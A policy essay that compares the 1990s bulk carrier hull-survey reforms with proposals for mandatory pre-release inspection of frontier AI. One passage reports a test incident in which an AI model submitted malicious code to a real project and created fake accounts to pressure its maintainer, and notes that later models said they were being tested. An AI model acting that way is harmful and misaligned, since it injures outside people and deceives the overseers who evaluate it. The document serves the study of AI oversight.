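# Bulk carrier safety rules as a model for mandatory inspection of AI systems before release

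## The ship regime, the AI proposal and the question of transfer

Bulk carriers are merchant ships that carry unpackaged dry cargo, such as iron ore, coal or grain, in large holds. A run of them sank in 1990 and 1991. Over the next fifteen years, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, and the private societies that survey ships tightened the rules. Surveyors had to inspect ageing hulls much more closely, new ships had to be stronger, and crews got flood alarms and free-fall lifeboats. Governments now face the question of whether to require inspection of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems before developers may release them. The bulk carrier rules offer one model, but how well they would suit AI depends a good deal on what an inspector would measure. A surveyor can measure a hull's plates and frames, but nobody has yet agreed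 what the equivalent would be inside an AI system.

### The ship and its overseers

Bulk carriers date from the 1950s, according to *Bulk Carrier Safety*, the IMO's outline of the rules. Watertight steel walls called transverse bulkheads run from side to side and divide the hull into holds. A ship that can carry 36,000 tonnes may have five holds, and one that can carry 250,000 tonnes may have as many as nine, according to Marineshelf's 2012 blog post *IMO and the safety of bulk*. Large hatch covers close the holds from above and have to keep the sea out. A double bottom, two layers of plating with a space between them, lies beneath the cargo.

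The sides of the classic bulk carrier have no second layer. On these single-side-skin ships, the outer plating is also the wall of the hold, stiffened by frames welded to its inner face, so one thickness of steel separates the ore from the sea. A UK government guidance note quotes the international safety treaty for merchant ships, which describes this as "a hold bounded by the side shell". If a forward hold floods, the bulkhead behind it can collapse and the ship can sink within minutes.

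That treaty is the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). Governments negotiate and amend it at the IMO, which cannot fine an owner or hold a ship. Enforcement falls first to the flag state, the country where the owner registers the ship, which must certify that the ship meets the treaty. Most flag states hand much of this work to classification societies, private technical bodies that write rules for a ship's structure and machinery and send surveyors to check ships against them. A society that acts for a flag state is called a "recognized organization". The same societies also serve shipbuilders, shipowners and insurers. *Comparison Class and Vetting* (2024) describes this double role. It was published by the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), which sets common minimum requirements for its members. The port state, the country whose port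 a ship enters, may also inspect a foreign ship and detain it.

### The reforms in outline

The IMO's Assembly responded quickly, adopting interim measures on 6 November 1991. The measures, set out in *Safety of Ships Carrying Solid Bulk Cargoes* (1991), called on governments, classification societies and owners to examine the welds of the side frames at the earliest opportunity. Permanent rules took longer. The dates below come from the IMO and from the *Bulk Carrier Casualty Report 2024* (2024) by INTERCARGO, the association of dry cargo shipowners.

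| Date | Step | Ships it concerned |
|---|---|---|
| November 1991 | Interim measures, including close-up surveys of side frames | In service |
| 1993 | Guidelines for the Enhanced Survey Programme (ESP), a scheme of closer hull surveys for bulk carriers and oil tankers | In service |
| January 1996 | The ESP becomes mandatory under SOLAS | In service |
| November 1997 | A conference adopts SOLAS chapter XII, with extra safety measures for bulk carriers (in force July 1999) | New and in service |
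| December 2002 | The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopts a rule requiring water level alarms on all bulk carriers | New and in service |
| December 2004 | The committee rewrites chapter XII and allows a double side skin as an alternative to the single one (in force July 2006) | New, as to the double skin |

Two inquiries into ship losses drove the sequence of rules. In 1995, while the structural rules were still in draft, the IMO reviewed recent losses to see whether the ships had undergone enhanced surveys, and it urged immediate measures. A 1998 report on the sinking of the bulk carrier *Derbyshire* then prompted the review that produced the 2002 measures.

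### Frontier AI and inspection before release

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, add the condition that the models must be capable enough to endanger public safety. The boundary moves under either definition. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, point out that a model that was at the frontier a year ago is now outdated and widely available.

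Deciding which ships to regulate is easier than deciding which AI models to regulate. The strength rules for new bulk carriers start at a length of 150 metres and a cargo density of 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre, and neither figure becomes outdated. For AI, Trager and colleagues suggest licences for models whose training takes more than, for example, 10^24 arithmetic operations. They expect regulators to adjust the number as algorithms grow more efficient, which regulators would have to do often. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, so a fixed threshold would soon miss models as capable as those it first covered.

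A pre-deployment inspection is an examination of an AI system by someone other than its developer, completed before the system may be released or used. It is mandatory if the law requires it and release depends on the result. Most testing today is not mandatory. Developers of frontier models often report voluntarily to government AI safety institutes and work with private evaluators, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) likewise describes safety verification as largely the responsibility of the companies themselves or evaluators under contract. A developer in that position can choose the tester, limit the questions and release the model whatever the result.

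Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, distinguish auditors inside the AI company, outsiders whom the company selects or pays, and outsiders independent of it, such as public bodies. The ship regime suggests that a mandatory inspection does not need fully independent inspectors, since the owner picks and pays the classification society but its survey is still compulsory.

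Opinions differ on how far AI evaluation should be compulsory. In *Required Evaluations* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) argued that requiring independent evaluation, where warranted, would provide a check on false claims and risky systems. Some commenters wanted mandatory audits for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers build other products. Others thought the government should require internal impact assessments instead of independent audits, at least for high-risk systems. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) argues that every other safety-critical technology needs certification before use, while AI enters hospitals and financial markets on little more than the vendor's word and informal audits. This slightly overstates the contrast, since China, for one, is exploring safety assessment through law, as the World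 Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025) notes.

The bulk carrier rules were only partly "pre-deployment". Every measure in the table before 1997 dealt with ships already in service. Chapter XII then set its most demanding standard for new ships, which had to survive the flooding of any one hold. Existing ships carrying heavy cargoes such as iron ore had to survive flooding of the foremost hold only, and their deadlines depended on age. A ship of twenty years or more had until its next intermediate or periodic survey after July 1999, while a ship under fifteen could wait until it passed that age.

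Starting with older ships made sense because those aged fifteen years and over made up 89 per cent of bulk carrier casualties between 1991 and 2000, according to American Bureau of Shipping figures in Professional Mariner's *IMO panel proposes changes to make new bulkers safer*. Seafarers' representatives still thought the IMO had done too little about these ships, and David Heindel of the Seafarers International Union called the lack of retrofitting in the 2002 package "scandalous". *Who Rules the Future?* (Fuhrmann, 2026) describes how classification societies now oversee a vessel throughout its life.

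An AI scheme that required inspection only before release would therefore leave out much of the 1990s programme. A closer counterpart would be repeated examination of models already in use, including those released before any rule existed. A half-built ship endangers no one at sea, whereas *Catastrophic Liability* argues that the risks from AI begin during development, because a model may be stolen or escape its developer's control before release. An inspection at release can come too late to address those risks and too early to catch problems that appear in use.

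### Who has compared AI governance with shipping

Several authors have compared AI governance with the IMO, mostly to consider how governments might be supervised. Ho and colleagues outline an international body that would set standards for advanced AI and perhaps monitor compliance. The least intrusive form of monitoring they describe is self-reporting by states, as under the Paris Agreement on climate change. At the most intrusive, inspectors might visit large data centres, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. The IMO falls between the two, along with the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering. Such bodies check that states adopt good rules and, in some cases, that they enforce them.

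Trager and colleagues build more on the comparison, proposing an International AI Organization that would certify states and leave each state to regulate its own firms. Countries in the scheme would refuse imports whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states. The IMO interests them because its audits have force even though it has no power to enforce them. If a state falls short of key standards, other countries may turn its ships away or detain them in port. This kind of certificate covers a government's oversight, not the safety of any particular ship or model.

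The World Internet Conference also cites ICAO and the IMO as examples, for their common technical standards, accident investigation and continuous auditing. But it warns that AI governance cannot simply replicate existing institutions, because AI systems generate new content, act with some autonomy, keep evolving and spread across many fields at once. The earlier *Learning from the past for designing AI global governance systems* (2020) examines a different piece of maritime law, the Maritime Labour Convention, alongside the Bretton Woods system of economic cooperation and the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA.

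Ship classification has had less attention. According to a comment piece in Tech Monitor, Lloyd's Register published its first classification of ships in 1764, and merchants, investors and insurers came to depend on it. The piece argues that AI would benefit from similar third-party assurance, chiefly because consumers and businesses do not trust AI enough to adopt it. This argument concerns commercial confidence and does not establish whether the assurance would catch a dangerous system.

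Nobody seems to have published a detailed comparison between the bulk carrier reforms and the inspection of AI models. Stein and colleagues come closest in method. They studied nine auditing regimes to work out who should audit advanced AI, including those for aircraft, radio devices and medical software, but not shipping. A parallel between a survey of side frames and an evaluation (a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves) therefore has only its own reasoning to support it, unless a named author has drawn it.

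### Reasoning by analogy, one part at a time

Analogies can influence how people think about policy. *AI is Like…*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, collects 55 analogies for AI and traces their influence from the invention of a technology to its treatment in court. It describes a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" leaned towards law-and-order responses, while people who read about it as a "virus" put more weight on measures like those used in public health. A majority of the second group still favoured law and order, but it was smaller than in the first.

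The review also notes that framing AI as a product invites product safety rules, which may miss risks that arise while a model is still in development. Comparisons with international bodies carry similar assumptions. A proposal for an "IAEA for AI", for example, implicitly likens AI to nuclear material. A comparison with hull surveys also assumes that the danger is in the object, as corrosion is in a ship's frame, and that a close enough inspection will find it.

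Even so, the Institute for Law & AI does not reject analogies. It argues that a comparison cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a given purpose, and that extending existing law by analogy often takes less effort than starting again. *Putting Private AI Governance into Action* (2025), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, is more wary and cautions that analogies narrow the imagination. AI may itself help govern AI, and a regulator who adopts an old framework may never think to use it that way. This is a fair objection to importing a whole regime, but it has less force against borrowing one part for a stated reason.

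Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) supports the same conclusion. The company brought together experts on ICAO, the IAEA, several financial bodies and two scientific ones, but none on the IMO. It concluded that it was more useful to ask which functions of these institutions AI governance needs, and that searching for the best institutional analogy was the wrong exercise.

To judge whether the ship regime could transfer to AI, we need to ask what each part of it depends on and whether AI has an equivalent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives an example from finance. The FATF's standards against money laundering depend on the banks that money passes through. The nearest equivalent in AI is the cloud company that rents out computing power, but a developer with its own machines doesn't need one, so the arrangement would not reach that developer. Similarly, detention in port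 depends on ships having to enter a port eventually. A hull survey depends on steel that a surveyor can reach and measure, and on an agreed point at which the owner has to replace it. It is much less clear what the equivalent of either would be in an AI model.

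## Why bulk carriers sank, and whether AI has a comparable record

Three bulk carriers sank in 1989, twelve in 1990 and thirteen in 1991, according to *IMO and the safety of bulk carriers*, an IMO paper of 30 September 1996 reposted on Marineshelf's blog. Some of the ships broke apart and others disappeared without trace. A working group that Australia coordinated for the IMO counted 97 bulk carriers lost from all causes between 1990 and 1994, with 532 lives. It attributed 44 per cent of these losses to actual or possible structural damage or heavy weather.

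### From a rusty frame to a sinking ship

The trouble usually began with the side frames, which stiffen the ship's single layer of side plating. Salt water rusts steel much faster than fresh water, and bulk carriers on the North American Great Lakes often last fifty or sixty years, up to three times as long as ocean-going ships. Some cargoes speed up the damage, such as coal, which leaves behind sulphur that combines with condensation to form sulphuric acid. In 1991 the classification society Lloyd's Register reported on a ten-year-old ship whose owner estimated that the hold frames were losing half a millimetre of steel a year, and a full millimetre in places. The side plating of a bulk carrier may be only 20 to 29 millimetres thick. On one voyage from South America to Japan, a bracket that was in good condition at departure cracked and came off. Nobody noticed the crack because rust scale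 had formed a smooth surface over it.

According to Quirk's *Safety in Bulk Carriers*, a 1998 paper from the Australian Maritime Safety Authority, the most common sequence of failure began when corroded or cracked frames gave way and the ship lost plating, normally in a forward hold. Seawater then flooded the hold, and its weight strained the double bottom and the whole length of the hull. The wet ore could also turn to slurry and shift.

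Naval architects had designed some bulk carriers to stay afloat with one hold full of water. But when IACS examined the question for the IMO, it found that on many loaded ships the bulkhead behind the flooded hold might not withstand what the IMO calls a "sloshing mixture of cargo and water". Once that bulkhead collapsed, the next hold flooded and the next bulkhead came under the same load. The Independent reported at the time that ships up to 300 metres long had sunk in less than a minute. The structure had little spare strength to stop the process. Quirk notes that designers had used computer programs to save steel without considering how corrosion would affect the thinner structure as the ship aged.

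Iron ore made all of this worse. It is so dense that a fully laden ship still has a lot of empty space in its holds. If the crew spreads the ore evenly, the centre of gravity is very low and the ship rolls quickly and violently. The Ship Structure Committee's *Bulk Carriers* explains that crews therefore often load every other hold and pile the ore twice as high. The ship then rolls more gently, but large shear forces build up at the bulkheads between full and empty holds. The side frames also flex more in a partly filled hold, and there is plenty of room above the ore for seawater.

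High-tensile steel, which became popular in the 1980s, reduced the margin further. It is stronger than mild steel, so builders could use side plates of 20 millimetres where they had once needed 24 to 29. But it rusts just as quickly, so a thinner plate becomes dangerously weak sooner. In 1995 the trade journal Lloyd's Shipping Economist pointed out that classification rules had always relied on experience with earlier generations of ships, and called the new steel "a step into the unknown".

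Cargo handling also damaged ships. Some terminals poured ore into ships at 16,000 tons an hour. IACS calculated that a delay of five to eight minutes in stopping such a conveyor could overload a ship by 10 per cent, and that an overload of this size in various holds could increase the bending load on the hull by up to 40 per cent. IACS found no evidence that fast loading harmed a sound hold in any other way. Terminals unloaded the ore with grabs weighing up to 36 tons, then used bulldozers and hydraulic hammers to free what had stuck between the frames. Lloyd's Register found that operators accepted the resulting damage as normal and had little idea how it might weaken the ship in bad weather.

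### How investigators established the cause

BTCE's *Structural Failure of Large Bulk Ships* (1994), a study by an Australian government research bureau, counted 50 structural failures worldwide between October 1989 and December 1991, and put the rate at about one for every 940 voyages by large bulk ships. In many cases investigators could not determine the cause because much of the evidence sank with the ships. They learned a good deal from the ships that had stayed afloat.

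Japan's 2002 study for the IMO included a list of casualties in which hull failure may have played a part, kept by the Japanese classification society ClassNK. For 1990 and 1991, the list has 35 ships of at least 20,000 tonnes. Eighteen were total losses, and twelve of those were carrying iron ore. The damage to the other seventeen shows what was probably happening to the ships that vanished. The *Tribulus*, only nine years old, lost part of its side shell in February 1990, and the *Pythia* flooded through wasted side plating that October, but both survived. The *Melete* sank south of Réunion in August 1991, reportedly on its way to have a crack in its first hold repaired, and only two of the 27 crew lived.

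INTERCARGO, the shipowners' association, analysed 29 fatal accidents between 1990 and 1994 and found plate failure in 55 per cent of them. Iron ore was the cargo in 67 per cent of cases. Human error explained a third of all losses but only a tenth of the fatal accidents. Investigations by the classification societies reached similar conclusions. IACS's *Bulk Carriers* (2018) names corrosion and cracking inside the cargo holds as the principal factors, with incorrect loading and damage during unloading as possible contributors. Owners and classification societies each had reasons to blame somebody else, so their agreement that the steel failed carries some weight.

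Japan's study covered a longer period, from 1978 to August 2000, and 1,126 deaths. It linked 785 of them to flooding after a structural failure, typically of the side shell. In another 52 cases, heavy weather damaged the hull but no water got in and nobody died, which is good evidence that ships could survive structural damage if they didn't flood.

The figure of 785 is less certain than it looks. Where the cause of a loss was unclear, Japan's experts relied partly on the ship's age and the density of its cargo to decide whether it was a structural failure. They therefore partly assumed the link between old ore carriers and hull failure that their study reported. They could not identify the flooded hold in cases that account for 367 of the deaths. A more recent review by Hermann, *Impact of Bulk Carrier Disasters on the Amendments To the SOLAS Convention*, attributes 55 to 75 per cent of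 failures to loss of watertight sides, but again counts only failures whose cause is known.

### The *Derbyshire*

The best-known loss, the *Derbyshire*, did not fit the pattern. It was a well-managed British ship, 294 metres long and four years old, built to carry either oil or dry cargo. It sank south of Japan in Typhoon Orchid on the night of 9 to 10 September 1980, carrying 157,000 tonnes of iron ore concentrate. All 44 people on board died, including two wives of crew members. It remains the largest British ship lost at sea.

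The government at first refused to hold a formal investigation because there was no physical evidence, but the families kept pressing for one. According to RINA's *Lessons from MV Derbyshire*, Peter Ridyard, a marine surveyor whose son had died on the ship, established that its five sister ships had cracks in the deck near frame 65, just in front of the superstructure at the stern. In 1986 one of the sisters, the *Kowloon Bridge*, reported a growing crack there before running aground off Ireland and breaking up. The government then ordered an investigation. Its 1989 report rejected a break at frame 65 as improbable and concluded only that "the forces of nature probably overwhelmed the ship".

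An expedition sponsored by the International Transport Workers' Federation found the wreck in June 1994, about 4,200 metres down. The government asked Lord Donaldson what to do next. He and two technical assessors drew up thirteen possible explanations for the sinking and ranked them by risk. The most likely was that waves had broken the forward hatch covers. Survey expeditions in 1996 and 1997 cost £2.7 million, according to The Independent's *Sunk cargo ship's crew cleared of negligence*, and brought back more than 130,000 photographs.

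Van Griethuysen, who advised the judge on technical matters, describes in *The Derbyshire Re-opened Formal Investigation* (2001) what investigators learned from pictures of the wreckage. It lay in a fairly small area, so the hull had not broken apart at the surface, which ruled out the theory that it had broken at frame 65. The hatch covers had failed under pressure from outside, whereas in a capsize the falling ore would have pushed them outwards.

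In March 1998 two official assessors agreed that the Derbyshire's hatch covers had collapsed, but they blamed the crew for failing to secure a small hatch at the bow. They believed that the bow had slowly filled with water, lowering the ship until large waves broke over the covers. A third assessor had resigned before publication. The families were outraged, according to Marine Link's *Derbyshire Ruling* (2000). The Deputy Prime Minister, John Prescott, told Parliament that the survey was "new and important evidence" and that he would reopen the investigation (Hansard, 1998). The High Court heard the case over 54 days between April and July 2000, according to The National Archives' *Transport Ministries*.

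The judge, Mr Justice Colman, cleared the crew. Former captains testified that leaving the hatch open in such weather was inconceivable. Water could get in more easily through ventilators on the foredeck, which were weak enough for waves to knock off. Waves had already knocked off ventilators on the sister ships and on earlier voyages of the *Derbyshire*.

To find out how much this flooding mattered, researchers reconstructed the typhoon by computer and ran a scale model of the ship in a Dutch wave tank. They estimated the chance that at least one wave during the storm would break the first hatch cover:

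| Wave height | Ship's speed | State of the bow | Chance of a hatch-breaking wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 2 knots | Intact | About 0% |
| Best estimate | 2 knots | Ballast tank flooded | 43% |
| Best estimate | 2 knots | Store and ballast tank flooded | 93% |
| 10% higher | 2 knots | Intact | 4% |
| 10% higher | 2 knots | Store flooded | 42% |
| 10% higher | 4 knots | Intact | 74% |

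Small changes mattered so much because the method combined the risk from every wave impact, and the ship took several hundred in the storm. If *p* is the chance that a single impact exceeds the breaking pressure, the chance of at least one such impact in *n* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 500 impacts, a *p* of one in 100,000 gives a total risk of 0.5 per cent, while a *p* of one in 1,000 gives 39 per cent. The tank tests were short and often produced few or no impacts above the breaking pressure, so the researchers had to extrapolate from weaker ones. The court appointed a statistician acceptable to all sides to choose the curve for the extrapolation.

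The underlying fault was in the rules. The *Derbyshire*'s hatch covers complied with a 1966 international convention that required them to be designed for a load equal to 1.71 metres of seawater. The convention did not require anyone to calculate the load at which they would collapse, which was 4.2 metres. Colman called the standard "seriously deficient" for ships of this kind, as quoted by TradeWinds, and made 24 recommendations, according to Hansard (2000). A surveyor looking for corrosion would have had no reason to stop the ship from sailing.

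### What the losses told inspectors

Regulators learned from the casualties where to look. A 254,000-tonne bulk carrier has more than 54,000 square metres of outer hull alone, and no surveyor can examine all of that and the steel inside equally closely. Japan's study identified the flooded hold or holds in 50 of the total losses it attributed to structural failure. In 23 of these, water had entered the foremost hold, alone or along with others, although a bulk carrier has several holds.

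Lessons from one ship also applied to others. IACS notes that a bulk carrier of 30,000 tonnes usually has the same structural layout as one of 80,000. Shipping records also include voyages that ended safely, so analysts could calculate failure rates. BTCE used voyage data to estimate how age, flag, cargo and route affected the risk of failure. It concluded that inspecting one ship in three would have picked out 93 per cent of those that later failed. That figure is probably too high, since BTCE tested the method on the same voyages it had used to develop it. Even so, the calculation required data on dozens of failures and thousands of uneventful voyages.

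### AI's incident records

AI has public records of failure. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) introduced the AI Incident Database, citing aviation as an industry that learns from such collections. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that gathers incidents from news reports. These collections show the variety of things that go wrong, but they mix very different systems. A self-driving car that kills a pedestrian and a video app that recommends disturbing clips to children both count as AI incidents, and an inspector of one would learn little from the other. Press coverage also determines much of what gets recorded, and the collections have no equivalent of BTCE's voyage data to show how often similar systems worked without trouble.

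Two laws now require developers to report some failures directly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition covers death or injury caused by theft of a model or loss of control over it, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The reports are confidential, but the office will publish anonymised summaries starting in 2027.

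The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as posing systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

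Both laws should eventually produce better records than press reports can. But they mostly cover harm that has already happened, while some of the best evidence in shipping came from damage on ships that got home, such as a cracked frame, which would not have met either law's definition.

A July 2026 incident illustrates the gap. During a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The test had left the model with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026). Yet the incident probably falls outside both reporting duties, because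 nobody was hurt and the model was deceiving an outsider, not its developer.

The institute could run the event again, which was impossible with the *Derbyshire*. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes replays in which the institute told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks did not fall, even though the model, when asked separately, often said that attacking would be harmful. This makes it hard to argue that the model simply believed the target was fictional, much as the position of the wreckage made it hard to argue that the *Derbyshire* had broken in two at the surface.

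The replays measured how often the behaviour occurred under different conditions, but they did not find a faulty part. A ship inspector with only that kind of information would know that certain ships sank in certain weather, but nothing about their side frames. How far the result applies to later models is also unclear. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output more often included statements that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. A bulk carrier, by contrast, kept much the same structure for twenty years or more, so a weakness found in one was worth looking for in its sister ships long afterwards.

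### Whether to wait for failures

One could conclude that mandatory inspection of AI should wait until there is a comparable record, because rules written too early may direct inspectors to the wrong place. The *Derbyshire* shows how easily this can happen. In the mid-1980s, a rule based on the leading theory would have sent surveyors to frame 65, where they would have found real cracks but left the hatch covers as weak as before. In 1998, the official explanation would have supported better training in closing hatches. Investigators took twenty years to reach the right answer, and they needed evidence from the wreck and from wave-tank tests. A mistaken rule also costs money and can give false comfort to those who rely on the certificate.

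The main reply is that the first serious AI failure might be too destructive to learn from. The sinking of a bulk carrier typically killed a crew of twenty or thirty, and the industry could study the loss and carry on. Even so, waiting did serious harm. Quirk reports that governments that had resisted strengthening existing ships gave way only after two more bulk carriers sank with all hands in February 1997. A widely used AI model might fail in many places at once, or help someone cause a disaster far larger than a shipwreck. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argues more generally that trial and error is no use against a catastrophe that leaves nobody to learn from it. How much weight this reply deserves depends on how likely such a failure is, and the incident records are not enough to establish that.

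The shipping record also weakens the case for waiting because much of the relevant knowledge was available before the ships sank. Engineers could have calculated the collapse strength of the *Derbyshire*'s hatch covers if the rules had required it. Crews had seen waves tear off the ventilators and regarded this as an occupational hazard. Lloyd's Register looked into the losses in 1991 and found people in the industry who thought hull cracks were inevitable.

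*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments that want evidence before they regulate should begin with rules that help to produce it. A sensible start would be to require developers and testers to report near misses like the one in July 2026, along with how often similar tests pass without incident. Inspectors could then compare cases and calculate rates before anyone had died. They would still need a way to trace a pattern of bad behaviour to something inside the model that they could examine.

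## How an enhanced hull survey works

The Enhanced Survey Programme (ESP) connects a pattern of ship losses to parts of the hull that surveyors can examine. It specifies which parts they must look at, how closely, and what happens when a part has lost too much steel.

The IMO adopted the programme as guidelines in November 1993, in *Resolution A.744(18)* (1993), and later rewrote them as the 2011 ESP Code, in *Resolution A.1049(27)* (2011). The Code took effect in January 2014, according to Deutsche Flagge's *Amendment Status*. In 2019 the IMO replaced the full text, largely changing "should" to "shall", according to its *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 101st session* (2019). This revision took effect in January 2021 and kept the basic scheme. Palau International Ship Registry's summary, *SOLAS XI-1/2 ESP Code MSC.461(101)*, lists only a few changes of substance, such as clearer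 duties where two surveyors work together and rules on the number of measurements.

### The five-year cycle

A bulk carrier needs a certificate, valid for five years, that its structure is sound. A surveyor examines the ship every year. An intermediate survey takes place at the second or third annual survey, or between the two. The renewal survey, which is the most thorough, may start at the fourth annual survey and must finish by the fifth anniversary. Surveyors must also inspect the outside of the ship's bottom at least twice in five years, and once the ship is fifteen years old, the owner must put it in dry dock for these inspections.

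The Code distinguishes between an overall survey, which gives a general picture of the hull, and a close-up survey, in which the surveyor gets near enough to see the details of each part, "normally within reach of hand". The IMO has tightened this definition slightly since its 2008 rules for ships with a double side skin, in *Resolution MSC.261(84)*, which had "preferably" instead of "normally".

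At renewal, surveyors carry out an overall survey of nearly every tank and space, and the close-up work grows with the ship's age. These are the minimum requirements for a single-side-skin ship in the Code of 2011:

| Ship's age | Close-up survey of side frames at renewal | Thickness measurements at renewal | Close-up survey of side frames every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 years | 25% in the forward hold, selected frames elsewhere | Suspect areas only | No set minimum |
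| 5 to 10 years | All in the forward hold, 25% in each other hold (50% on ships of 100,000 tonnes or more) | Also two sections across the deck, some side plating near the waterline, and parts under close-up survey | No set minimum |
| 10 to 15 years | All in the forward hold and one other, 50% in the rest | Also every deck plate outside the line of the hatches, two cross-sections of the hull, and more plating near the waterline | Lower part of 25% in the forward hold |
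| Over 15 years | All frames in all holds | Also a third cross-section and every bottom plate | Lower part of 25% in the forward hold and one other |

Once a ship is ten years old, its intermediate survey has to cover almost as much as its previous renewal survey did, so the ship undergoes something close to a full renewal survey every two or three years. On ships of 20,000 tonnes or more, two surveyors must together carry out the third renewal survey and every renewal and intermediate survey after it.

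These percentages are minimums. If the surveyor finds that repairs are necessary in the first quarter of the frames in a hold, they must examine every frame in that hold and enough frames in the other holds to establish their condition. The annual survey is therefore fairly quick for a ship in good condition, but a single bad sample can greatly increase the work.

Besides the frames, surveyors check the hatch covers and ballast tanks. Each year they watch the crew open and close the hatch covers in the forward quarter of the ship and at least one other set, choosing the extra sets so that they see every cover within five years. At renewal they also test the seals, usually by spraying them with a hose, and have the ballast tanks filled to the top of their air pipes to find leaks.

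### Preparing the ship

The owner must agree on a written plan with the flag state, or with the classification society acting for it, before a renewal survey may begin. The same rule applies to the intermediate survey of a ship more than ten years old. This plan is the "planning document" in the 1993 guidelines and the "survey programme" in the Code.

The owner first fills in a questionnaire. It covers how surveyors will reach each part of each hold, whether the ship has carried corrosive cargoes such as high-sulphur coal, what the owner's inspections found over the last three years, and any hull defects that port inspectors have reported. The survey programme then names the places for close-up survey, the sections to measure and the tanks to test. It also lists recent damage to the ship and, for design-related damage, any known cases on sister ships.

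For each type of part, the programme also records the original thickness, the minimum thickness and the thickness at which corrosion becomes "substantial". The surveyor, the owner's representative, the ship's master and the firm taking the measurements go over these limits at a meeting before work starts, which makes it harder to argue afterwards that a thin frame is good enough.

The crew or a contractor must then clear the holds and tanks of water, dirt, oil and loose rust scale, any of which may hide a defect. The spaces need enough light to reveal cracks and corrosion, and enough oxygen to breathe. At least two experienced people must wait at the hatch with rescue equipment while the surveyor is inside. The surveyor should not go ahead if they think the access is inadequate or unsafe.

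Much of the work is reaching the frames. On ships under 100,000 tonnes, surveyors may examine the lower part of a frame from a portable ladder up to five metres long. On larger ships they generally need scaffolding, lifts or hydraulic platforms. They can also inspect the frames from a raft in a partly flooded hold, if the hold is strong enough to carry the water. The Code allows this only if conditions are calm, the water is expected to rise no more than 25 centimetres, and there is not even a thin sheen of oil on the surface.

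### Judging paint and measuring steel

The paint is the first thing to assess, since steel under sound paint corrodes much less. The Code has three grades:

| Grade | Condition of the coating |
|---|---|
| GOOD | Only minor spots of rust |
| FAIR | Local breakdown at edges and welds, or light rust over 20% or more of the area, but not bad enough to be POOR |
| POOR | General breakdown over 20% or more of the area, or hard scale over 10% or more |

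The coating's grade affects how much work follows. Where the coating is GOOD, the surveyor may do less close-up inspection and take fewer measurements, but must still do enough of both to confirm the average condition of the steel underneath. A ballast tank with a bad grade is examined every year unless the owner renews the coating.

Technicians normally measure thickness with ultrasound. A probe on one face of the steel sends a pulse of sound through it and times the echo from the other face, so nobody has to cut the plate. Unless the classification society takes the measurements itself, the owner must use a certified firm. To be certified, a firm must submit its technicians' qualifications and its procedures for calibrating equipment, pass an audit, and demonstrate its work on board a ship. It must renew the certificate at least every three years and can lose it for measuring or reporting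 improperly.

A surveyor from the society still checks a certified firm's figures, and must be on board for enough of the measuring to control the process. Measurement and close-up survey of the same part must happen together, so the surveyor can compare the reading with the steel. The firm's report lists the location, original thickness and measured thickness for each reading, along with the date and the technicians' names. The surveyor reviews the report and countersigns the cover.

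Corrosion counts as substantial when a part has lost more than 75 per cent of the metal it is allowed to lose but is still within the limit. Suspect areas are those with substantial corrosion and any others the surveyor considers "prone to rapid wastage". When surveyors find substantial corrosion, they must order more measurements around it before they can record the survey as complete. At later surveys, they must examine the suspect areas again and remeasure any substantial corrosion.

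### A worked example

A hypothetical fifteen-year-old bulk carrier has just completed its renewal survey. One side frame in the forward hold is 12 mm thick. If the frame is allowed to lose 25 per cent of its thickness, or 3 mm, the minimum is 9 mm.

The 25 per cent limit is an assumption. The Code contains no general figure and leaves the flag state or its classification society to give the owner the limits for each ship. The Code does set the 75 per cent threshold, so substantial corrosion starts here at a loss of 2.25 mm (0.75 × 3 mm), when the frame is 9.75 mm thick.

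The two corrosion rates below come from the ship that Lloyd's Register reported on in 1991.

| | Losing 0.5 mm a year | Losing 1 mm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Thickness at an intermediate survey in year 2 | 11 mm | 10 mm |
| Thickness at an intermediate survey in year 3 | 10.5 mm | 9 mm |
| Corrosion becomes substantial (below 9.75 mm) | After 4 years 6 months | After 2 years 3 months |
| Frame reaches the minimum (9 mm) | After 6 years | After 3 years |
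| Thickness at the renewal survey in year 5, if nobody repairs it | 9.5 mm | 7 mm |

At the slower rate, the system works well if technicians measure the frame in year five. The frame crossed the threshold six months earlier and has a year left before it reaches the minimum. The surveyor can renew the certificate, but somebody has to measure the frame again at each annual survey.

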